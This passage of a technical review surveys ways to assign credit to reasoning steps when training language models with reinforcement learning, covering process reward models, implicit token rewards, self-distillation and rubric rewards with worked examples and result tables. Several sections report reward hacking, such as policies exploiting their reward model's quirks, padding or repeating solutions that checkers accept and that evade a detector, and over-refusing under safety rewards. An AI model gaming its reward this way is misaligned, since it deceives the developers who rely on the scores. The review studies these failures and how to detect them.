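VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points over GRPO, while adding the average step score made every model worse than GRPO. Liu and colleagues also offer evidence that correct beginnings are worth keeping. On 8 of 30 competition questions, all 32 attempts failed, but continuing from the correct part of a failed attempt produced a right answer. The comparison is uneven because they tried 32 continuations from each beginning, which could add as many as 1,024 attempts per question.

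VeriGate instead uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the reward model's step scores only when every attempt fails, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

VeriGate's average accuracy across six benchmarks was about 3.0 percentage points higher than GRPO's for this model and 1.6 points higher for one with 7 billion parameters. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% because they average the relative improvements. When step scores were the only reward, the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for VeriGate.

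When VeriGate uses step scores, it adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then normalizes these sums within the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the sums for a problem by the same amount has no effect on training. The proof doesn't cover padding a response with extra high-scoring steps, because this raises the sums for earlier steps more than for later ones. The main protection against padding is that VeriGate uses step scores only on problems the policy can't yet solve.

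A developer can also use step scores without a policy gradient. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a model that answers questions by searching documents. They generated alternative next steps, had a reward model judge whether each was logical and supported by the documents, and turned the results into preference pairs for DPO. The trained model gave exactly the right answer to 34.5% of questions on average across five datasets, compared with 32.7% when they built the pairs without the reward model. Search-R1, which learns from final answers through reinforcement learning, averaged 32.0%.

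### Checking steps by rule

In some tasks, software can check the reasoning steps, so training doesn't need a learned reward model that the policy could exploit. Kim, Wang and colleagues tested this in chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026). They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples of analysis in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the analysis includes claims about whether it captures a piece, the likely continuation and the player's chance of winning. Software can extract these claims and check them against the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

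During reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, the reward combined the correctness of the chosen move with a weighted average of the claims' scores. The researchers called this verifiable process supervision. They gave more weight to the kinds of claims the model most often got wrong and updated the weights throughout training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Best move found | Error in claimed winning chance | Continuation moves matching Stockfish | Chosen move matches the model's own analysis |
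|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format examples only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Then GRPO on the final move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Then verifiable process supervision | 53.6% | 0.218 | 37.6% | 97.8% |

Training only on the final move greatly improved the model's choices but made its stated analysis less accurate. More than a quarter of the time, the model didn't choose the move its analysis rated highest. Adding checks of the analysis's claims to the reward prevented this without making the move choices less accurate, though they didn't get noticeably better either. The improvement in the analysis is partly expected, since the reward covered much of what the table measures. Kim and colleagues report the same pattern on GSM8K, where outcome-only training improved the answers but made the arithmetic in the steps worse.

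Although the software checks each claim, all the results go into a single score for the response. This doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because every token still gets the same credit and a true claim in a poor analysis is discouraged along with the false ones.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used a similar design to compare process and outcome rewards for a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their process reward is the share of a solution's steps whose calculations match GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They trained the model with GRPO on five mixtures of process and outcome reward.

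| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 53.8% |

The process reward alone beat the outcome reward alone by 10 percentage points. One likely reason is that the process reward gives credit to partly correct solutions, even when a weak model fails all five attempts at a problem. The process reward also uses more information than the outcome reward, because it needs a worked solution to every problem, and the last calculation in that solution usually gives the final answer.

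Process-only training produced worse reasoning than outcome-only training, although according to the paper's abstract, process rewards lead to more valid steps and more appropriate lengths. On the 45 solutions the researchers examined, only 22% of those from process-only training were logically valid, compared with 40% for outcome-only training. Their lengths also differed more from the reference, by 6.5 steps instead of 3.6. The mixture with 90% process reward did best on validity, at 60%. Every result comes from a single training run, so a repeat could change the ranking of the mixtures, particularly the odd dip at 10% process reward.

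### Reducing the weight of step rewards over time

Long tasks should benefit most from step rewards, because one final score has to cover many actions. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this on agents that edit film trailers. The agents chose shots, put them in order, set the cutting points and, in the longest task, added sound and transitions. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 tasks from other films.

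One language model scored each turn of the agent's work. Comparison with the real trailer, scores from a second language model, or both determined the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues normalized the two rewards separately and combined them:

advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

They compared three settings, which were outcome rewards alone (λ = 0), λ fixed at 0.5, and λ held at 0.5 for 20 updates and then lowered to zero over the next 10. Each run lasted 50 updates. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a run counts as unfinished if the agent reached a limit on its work before completing the task.

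| Training | Average over all tasks | Longest task | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Decaying process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With a fixed process weight, the agent kept gathering evidence and often failed to deliver a result. The decaying weight preserved much of the early benefit and avoided most of these failures. Nearly all of the decaying weight's advantage over outcome rewards came from the longest task. The two methods scored almost the same on the three shorter tasks, averaging 0.568 and 0.559.

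Zhao and colleagues' suggested explanation is that a single score for a whole attempt can't separate its good turns from its bad ones. In the untrained model's attempts at the longest task, the process judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad. Attempts at the shorter tasks were more uniform, with only 9% to 12% bad turns, so one score fitted most of their turns fairly well.

The researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing when the fixed-weight run began to fail, so another task would probably need a different schedule. They appear to have trained each version only once, though they repeated the evaluation four times.

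### Signs of trouble during a run

The clearest warning sign is a process reward that rises while outcomes stay flat or fall. In the video-editing run with a fixed weight, this started after update 30. Developers can see this only if they record outcomes even when they don't train on them, as Cheng and colleagues did in their runs with step scores alone.

When a policy rarely finds a right answer, scoring its steps with a second process reward model that wasn't used in training can help show whether it has learned the quirks of the first. Agrawal and colleagues made this comparison on problems so hard that every method solved less than 2% of them. The policy trained only on step scores averaged 0.51 from the reward model used in its training, but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The large gap for the first policy suggests that it had learned the quirks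 of its own reward model.

Another sign is that solutions grow longer, split into more steps or shrink to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues found the problem with step labels by tracking the average number of steps, which kept rising when VPPO rewarded the whole correct section.

Repeated checking is harder to interpret because it can be useful. The video-editing agent with a fixed process weight made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for the agent trained only on outcomes. The agent with a decaying weight had the best scores, even though it made 100 calls per task, wrote the longest reasoning and corrected itself most often. More checking is therefore a problem mainly when the agent finishes fewer tasks or produces worse results.

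These signs can appear very late. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of step scores in one run that also used answer checks, training looked normal until update 361. Then the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and by update 365 training had collapsed. The researchers tried giving such solutions no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. They saved a copy of the model only every 50 updates, so testing only the saved copies would have revealed the collapse too late.

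## Assigning credit to steps without step labels

Step labels require human work, a lot of computation or a capable judge. Developers can avoid them by inferring each step's credit from outcomes or preferences, by asking a general model about each step, or by using written feedback such as an error message.

### What outcome data can reveal in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from total rewards is not fundamentally much harder than learning from a reward for every step. Their procedure takes responses that each have only a total reward and looks for step rewards that add up to those totals. Suppose responses with steps X and Y earn 0.5, those with X and Z earn 0.4, and those with Y and Z earn 0.3. The only step rewards that fit are 0.3 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.1 for Z. In general, the procedure picks the step rewards whose sums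 match the totals with the smallest squared error. It fits them on half of the data and uses them to fill in step rewards for the other half. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then train on that second half.

The theorem limits the error in a policy's estimated average reward:

error ≲ H^1.5 × √(C × log(K/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of responses and K is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the number of steps doubles, keeping the error bound fixed takes eight times as many responses. That is a large increase, but far slower growth than the exponential growth researchers had feared.

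The remaining term, C, measures how well the data covers what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, between how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes an action there and how often the old policy, which produced the data, did the same. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with one right and one wrong choice. The old policy guessed at random, and the new one is always right. The old policy produced a perfect response once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a ratio based on whole responses is 1,024. But if the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is only 2.

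For a language model, the situation normally includes all the text so far. At the last step, that text plus the final action is the whole response, so C is also 1,024. The comparison with step rewards still holds, because standard guarantees for learning from step rewards also depend on C. But C takes the much smaller value only if different texts can count as the same situation, for example because they have reached the same intermediate result.

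The theorem also covers only a policy's average total reward. Individual inferred step rewards can be wrong even when the total is right, because their errors can cancel. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, the true step rewards may be zero until the last step. Solution B to the pen problem, which reaches £7 through two errors, then counts as a success. Outcome data can therefore be enough to train a model to get right answers without being enough to train it to reason correctly.

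Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms. GRPO is consistent with this, since it doesn't infer step rewards. Jia and colleagues also extend their result to pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the advantage function of any policy, which measures how much a step changes that policy's expected outcome, can serve as an optimal process reward. Rewarding the expected outcome after the step, without subtracting the expected outcome before it, can lead to a worse policy. These findings support the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues.

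### Token scores from final answers

A practical way to split an outcome among tokens comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It uses two copies of a language model. One stays frozen while training adjusts the other, and each token gets an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the frozen copy)

The reward for a response is the sum of its token scores. Training requires only a label for whether the final answer is correct, and it raises the sum for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones. The token scores then require no extra labels or training, because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If the trained copy gives the "+" in Solution C a probability of 0.25 and the frozen copy gives it 0.50, the log-ratio is −0.69. A token with the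 same probability under both copies gets 0.

One solution alone doesn't determine whether the low score belongs on the "+" or on some other token. The model has to learn this by comparing many solutions, much as the step rewards for X, Y and Z are learned. It also learns from Solution B, which is correct.

On MATH, these implicit reward models beat the baselines and took fewer resources to develop. More training problems and more responses per problem both helped, but more responses helped more. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement, which *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* presents as a surprise. But Math-Shepherd derives its labels from the final answers of sampled continuations, so they may contain little that the model couldn't learn from outcomes. The result doesn't show that accurate human labels would be useless.

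*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) brought the idea into reinforcement learning with a method called PRIME. One of DeepSeek's objections to process reward models was the resources needed to retrain them as the policy changes. PRIME can update its reward model on every batch because the update needs only the answer checks that training already performs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME then combines the token rewards with the outcome reward and compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

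Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved average performance on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the instruction-tuned model. This figure includes any improvement that ordinary answer checks would have produced on their own, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the token scores.

Cui and colleagues also report that the final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with 10% as much training data. According to the model card for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, it used 230,000 instruction examples, compared with Qwen's 2.5 million, and no separate data for the reward model, compared with Qwen's 618,000 examples. However, it used more prompts in reinforcement learning (150,000 against 66,000), with fewer responses per prompt (4 against 32).

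Later methods change what the reward model learns. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* trains it to estimate the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer, and uses the change in this estimate to score each token or step. The method also updates the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy didn't choose. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour, and alternate between updating the reward model and the policy. They argue that earlier methods either assume too much about the expert, such as access to its reward function, or have inherent weaknesses such as entropy collapse, in which the policy's responses lose their variety.

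### Token credit from the drift penalty

Process Reward Learning derives token credit from the drift penalty in the ordinary training objective. The current version of the paper, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), calls the method FRPO. GRPO usually penalizes each token only for its own drift. But an early token also affects which tokens follow, and therefore how far they drift. FRPO includes this effect:

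credit for a token = GRPO advantage − β × (sum of log-ratios for this token and all later ones)

Each log-ratio compares the token's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model. Suppose each line of Solution C were a single token, with log-ratios of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The sums from each line to the end are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. With β at 0.1, the credits are −1.49, −1.47 and −1.46, so the correct division gets slightly more blame than the voucher error. These differences come from the policy's drift from the starting model and don't show which line is wrong.

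Yao and colleagues add the correction after GRPO has normalized the rewards because normalization changes what GRPO maximizes. For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO in effect maximize 2 × arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. The slope of this function is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. If the penalty were part of the reward before normalization, GRPO would rescale it too and merge it into one number for the response.

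In the main experiment with a large model, FRPO raised the share of mathematics problems that the policy solved at least once in 16 attempts. The policy also kept more variety and drifted less than it did with the usual penalty. These benefits do not show that FRPO finds the faulty step.

### Sentence scores from preferences

Preferences between whole responses can also yield scores for smaller units. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores the text after each sentence and treats the change in score as that sentence's reward. If the prompt alone scores 0.2 and the scores after three successive sentences are 0.7, 0.5 and 1.1, the sentence rewards are +0.5, −0.2 and +0.6.

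Adding the changes in score from each sentence gives 0.9, which is the final score minus the score for the prompt. The middle scores cancel, so training on this sum would be the same as training an ordinary reward model. Instead, the model learns a weight for each sentence, which is higher when the text up to that sentence is closer in meaning to the whole response. Training then fits the weighted sum to human preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula.

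With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the sentence-level model beat a response-level one by 2.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. This is evidence that its overall scores are better, but not that its scores for individual sentences are right, because RewardBench doesn't test those. Because the model is trained on ambiguous preference data, it may also give a high score to a polite sentence that adds nothing.

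### Asking a general model about each step

A developer can instead ask an existing model whether a step helped. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng et al., 2026) does this with Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. The method, DM-PRM, shows the model the task and a log of the agent's actions and observations, then asks whether each step made progress toward completing the task, given everything earlier in the log. Unlike trained process reward models, DM-PRM needs no training on step data from the task.

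The software converts the answers into credit by comparing them with the other steps in the group:

credit = (probability of "yes" − average for the group) / standard deviation

advantage of a step = usual advantage + w × credit

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become credits of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The software never divides by less than 0.1, so tiny differences don't become large credits. Each step gets only its own credit, not the sum of later ones, so adding useless steps doesn't increase the credit of earlier steps.

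This is most useful when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO has nothing to compare. At the start of training, that happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The policy was small (1.5 billion parameters). The table shows success rates without and with DM-PRM. The other two base methods already assign some step credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same states.

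| Base method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO are large and appeared in all three ALFWorld training runs. The gains over the other methods are smaller and inconsistent. For example, in familiar rooms, adding DM-PRM to GiGPO lowered the success rate on two-object tasks from 81.1% to 67.8%.

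Fan and colleagues tested a crude rule for step credit, which gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step, and 0 to all other actions. After 60 updates, the agent trained with this rule succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which earned credit but didn't advance the task. Each of these figures comes from one training run.

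The choice of comparison group also affects what the agent learns. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases get low scores and its searches get high ones. Comparing all steps with one another taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches fixed this. Checking the average score for each kind of action could reveal the problem before training, but somebody still had to define the kinds for that website.

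On ALFWorld, the decision model's scores mostly didn't repeat the attempt's outcome, even though the log it reads also includes that outcome. The kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and useless actions scored the same in successful and failed attempts.

Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per run. Fan and colleagues conclude that step credit "need not be learned: it can be asked for". That is true for the agent's developer, but the company behind Jev had to train it, on unknown data that may have included tasks like these. The evidence covers two benchmarks and one small policy, and it is still unknown how well a much larger policy could learn to exploit the scores.

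### Reward models that write corrections

A yes/no answer says whether a step helped, while a correction also indicates what should replace it. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, train a reward model to output text. When it receives the rejected response from a preference pair, it learns to write the chosen one. When it receives the chosen response, it learns to copy it. The software then scores a new response by comparing it with the reward model's output:

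- Tokens before the first difference get +1.
- From there on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written a different one at that point, and 0 if it agrees.

For Solution C, the reward model might copy the first two lines and then write "8 − 1 = 7". The two correct lines and the 8 get +1, and the "+" gets −1. After "8 + 1 =", the reward model might also write 9, so the 9 gets 0. The method would also give −1 to an equally good synonym.

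The researchers tested this on safety training, where a policy can earn a high reward by refusing everything. They compared an ordinary reward model with their own, whose scores they used both token by token and summed into one score per response. They measured helpfulness with a separate reward model, and the safety win rate by having GPT-4 compare each trained model with the starting model.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safety win rate |
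|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.65 | 50% |
| Ordinary reward model | −12.23 | 60% |
| Text-output model, one score per response | −8.22 | 64% |
| Text-output model, token scores | −4.03 | 81% |

The last two rows use the same reward model and differ only in where the credit goes. Assigning it to individual tokens preserved much more helpfulness and improved safety. A model with 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Both models are old, and a stronger policy might have been less prone to blanket refusals.

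### Rereading an attempt after feedback

The policy itself can play the part of the reward model if it gets extra information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduce SDPO, which works as follows:

1. The policy writes an attempt.
2. The software collects feedback, such as an error message from running the code. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, that attempt can also serve as feedback.
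3. The software adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model reread the original attempt, computing the probability of each token again.
4. Training moves the policy's predictions toward those it made with the feedback.

This is self-distillation, because the model learns to match its own better-informed predictions. In effect, each possible token gets this advantage:

advantage = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

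Suppose a checker reports that Solution C should have given £7 instead of £9. If this feedback lowers the probability of the "+" from 0.5 to 0.1, the advantage of the "+" is log(0.2), or −1.61. If the probability of "−" rises from 0.4 to 0.8, it gets +0.69, even though the policy never wrote it. A token whose probability doesn't change, such as the 4 in the correct division, gets 0. GRPO would have given every token in Solution C −1.41.

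Rereading a response is much faster than writing a new one because the model can process all the tokens at once. But the quality of the signal depends on how well the model can use the feedback. The checker reports that the total is wrong, and the model has to infer that the voucher caused the error.

When an attempt succeeds, SDPO shows it to the model as the correct solution. The model would therefore reread Solution B with B itself as the example to follow, which would probably make both errors in B more likely.

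On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt from the same group, SDPO averaged about 70%, compared with 67% for GRPO. The largest gain was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with GRPO, but GRPO did better in biology with both models. SDPO's responses were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, with far fewer circular passages.

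Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO comes from the information in the feedback rather than from assigning credit to particular tokens. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages into one number per response. It did better with a separate advantage for each token, and best with advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

The kinds of feedback complement one another. After 60 updates, the policy reached 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with its own successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered the combined result to 44.5%, because it biased the rereading toward what the policy had already written.

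SDPO training eventually breaks down if the model that rereads the attempts changes as quickly as the policy. In that setup, accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 49.3% when the rereading model followed the policy slowly and 48.8% when it stayed frozen. SDPO also helps small models very little, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with it than with GRPO. DM-PRM improved a policy of that size, though on different tasks, plausibly because its judgments don't depend on the policy's own ability.

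### Two ways self-distillation can fail

SDPO assumes that the model does better with feedback, so moving toward its better-informed predictions should help. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this doesn't always follow. Their counterexample involves three possible responses. These made-up numbers show the same effect, for a small update of the idealized kind that the proof uses:

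| Response | Reward | Policy | Policy with feedback | After an SDPO-style update | After a DistIL-style update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 40% | 12.8% | 13.0% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 40% | 1% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 59% | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Average reward | | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

With feedback, the model is better on average because it writes the excellent response four times as often. But the mediocre response's probability changes by the largest ratio, falling from 40% to 1%. An update based on log-ratios therefore mainly suppresses that response, and most of the lost probability goes to the bad one. The average reward falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

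SDPO's other failure is that it can miss bad early decisions, because it compares predictions one token at a time without accounting for how a token affects the later text. Suppose a solution begins with a method that leads to a dead end. The feedback may barely change the probability of the first words and produce strong disagreement between the predictions only ten lines later. SDPO then corrects those later lines but not the choice of method. In a two-step problem that Agrawal and colleagues constructed, this kind of update never improves on an average reward of 1/3, whereas taking later disagreement into account leads to 2/5.

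Their method, DistIL, changes both parts. It adapts DAgger, an older technique in which an expert shows a learner what to do in the situations the learner gets itself into. The loss at each token is the cross-entropy:

loss = −sum over possible tokens of (probability with feedback × log(probability without feedback))

An idealized small step moves the policy a fraction of the way toward the better-informed predictions. In the table, moving a tenth of the way raises the average reward to 0.31. DistIL also assigns each token part of the disagreement that follows it, so a token that leads to more disagreement becomes less likely. The loss needs only samples of what the expert would write, so the expert could be a human or a model whose probabilities are hidden.

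The guarantee of improvement assumes that the policy can represent the required change and that the situations it encounters stay the same during the update. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real training run, so the experiments matter more than the guarantee. On the four science subjects, DistIL averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. With Olmo3-7B, the averages were 71.9%, 68.8% and 62.7%. Physics accounts for much of the lead over SDPO, and SDPO did slightly better in materials science with Olmo3-7B. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved slightly more problems than SDPO (48.2% compared with 46.7%).

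The researchers also trained on 738 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. GRPO did not change the models because every reward was zero. DistIL scored highest on most of the test benchmarks, and with the 4-billion-parameter model it led the next-best method by 3.8 percentage points on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The feedback in this experiment was a complete correct solution to each problem, which someone had to write or find, but the policy's steps did not need labels.

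## Scoring responses against separate written criteria

Many requests have no final answer that software can check. A question about a drug may require correct facts, a clear recommendation and a warning, and a response can get one of these right and another wrong. Developers can train models on such tasks by scoring each quality separately, and some methods also mark where in the response a fault occurs.

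### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the errors in a model's answers to factual questions. They trained one reward model for each of three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, with a score for each part of a sentence
- false or unverifiable facts, with a score for each sentence
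- missing information, with a score for the whole answer

The researchers chose these units because annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained one. The first two reward models give +1 to text without an error and −1 to text with one. The software multiplies the three scores by weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 and adds each result at the last token of the text it covers. A short sentence that is relevant but false scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and one that is relevant and true scores +0.8. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

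In an experiment with GPT-2, rewarding each sentence for how much it changed the toxicity score reduced toxicity more than giving a single reward for the whole text. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two runs differed mainly in where the reward arrived. The toxicity score, taken from the worst of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards.

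For the factual questions, the researchers also collected ordinary preferences from the same annotators. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question. The policy trained on separate rewards made fewer errors of every kind than the policy trained on preferences. Annotators also rated its answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, although only the preference policy was trained on overall judgments. One likely reason is that overall quality is hard to judge. The reward model for missing information picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the preference model did so in 57.2%, not far above chance.

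The separate rewards also conflicted. When the relevance reward was removed, the policy copied long passages from its sources and its answers became 76% longer. Without the reward for correct facts, its answers were short and often included made-up information. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each quality, and a new task may need new error types, annotations and reward models.

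### Scoring each sentence on five aspects

*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to preference pairs and replaced the annotators with GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored every sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each aspect so that one judgment wouldn't influence another. A weighted average combines the five scores into one number per sentence.

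Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. 2D-DPO first multiplies each token's log-ratio by the score of its sentence. It also compares sentences instead of whole responses, matching the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst of the rejected one until the shorter response has no sentences left. A good sentence in a long rejected response can therefore go unpenalized.

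The gains were small for models that had already been through preference training. Qwen2-7B-Instruct won 30.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, when trained with 2D-DPO. It won 29.4% with DPO and 29.8% with a version that scored sentences only on helpfulness. The margin of error was about two points, so these differences could be noise. The difference was clearer for a Llama model without earlier preference training, which won 6.9% with 2D-DPO and 3.7% with DPO. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

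### Turning a rubric into a reward

Rubric training usually gives up the sentence scores in exchange for criteria that fit each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for reinforcement learning in medicine and science. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Write the criteria.** A language model reads a question and a reference answer and lists what a good response should contain. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first. The criteria cover the formula, the recommendation and the reason for holding back.
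2. **Weight them.** Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common mistakes, which the researchers call pitfalls, count 0.9.
3. **Judge each one.** Another model, GPT-4o mini, decides whether the response meets each criterion.
4. **Combine the verdicts.** The software turns them into a single number between 0 and 1.
5. **Train with GRPO.** The policy writes 16 responses to each question.

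A fault can have a negative weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the fourth step that covers this case:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + sizes of negative weights for faults avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Suppose a rubric gives +5 for naming the right drug, +3 for stating the dose and −2 for recommending a dangerous combination. A response that names the drug, leaves out the dose and avoids the combination earns a reward of (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An empty response would earn 0.2 because it avoids the combination too. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase each pitfall as a goal, such as avoiding misinformation, and give it a positive weight.

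A second way to combine the verdicts is to have the judge read the whole rubric and give the response one score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but the weighted sum makes it easier to see where a score came from.

Either way, the policy learns from one number. The rubric shows which criteria a response met but not which parts met them, so GRPO gives an irrelevant paragraph as much credit as the rest. Very different responses can also get the same number. A reward of 0.5 could go to a response that names the right drug but recommends the dangerous combination, or to one that names the wrong drug but states a dose and avoids the combination.

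### Criteria for reasoning steps

A rubric can include criteria for the reasoning as well as the answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, call these process-level rubrics. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, has a criterion for showing that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780. For the pen problem, a rubric might have four equally weighted criteria:

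| Solution | 4 packs | Packs cost £8 | Subtracts the voucher | Answer is £7 | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with answer check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | +1.34 | +0.71 |
| B | No | No | No | Yes | 0.25 | −1.07 | +0.71 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.50 | −0.27 | −1.41 |

Training now discourages Solution B and penalizes Solution C much less. If the solutions are equally long, the correct division gets a total of +1.07 and the wrong one gets −1.07, so the update favors the correct one. But within Solution C, the two correct lines still get the same −0.27 as the voucher error. To give them different scores, the software has to attach each criterion to a step, as FaithMed does.

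Detailed criteria can also be too narrow. A student could work out that each pen costs two thirds of a pound and multiply by 12 to get £8. A strict judge would mark the first criterion as failed because the student didn't mention four packs.

### Grading the rigor of a proof

Proofs are a natural case for grading reasoning, because the problem often states the result and the work lies in justifying it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs and another, the verifier, to grade them. The verifier writes an analysis of a proof's faults and then gives a score:

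- 1 if the proof is complete and justifies every step
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap

Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. The verifier could therefore earn reward for correctly giving a flawed proof 0 even if it described a fault that wasn't there, a loophole much like the one in Solution B. To close it, Shao and colleagues trained a second check, called meta-verification, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The second check's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

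The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. If both parts follow the required format, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the self-analysis

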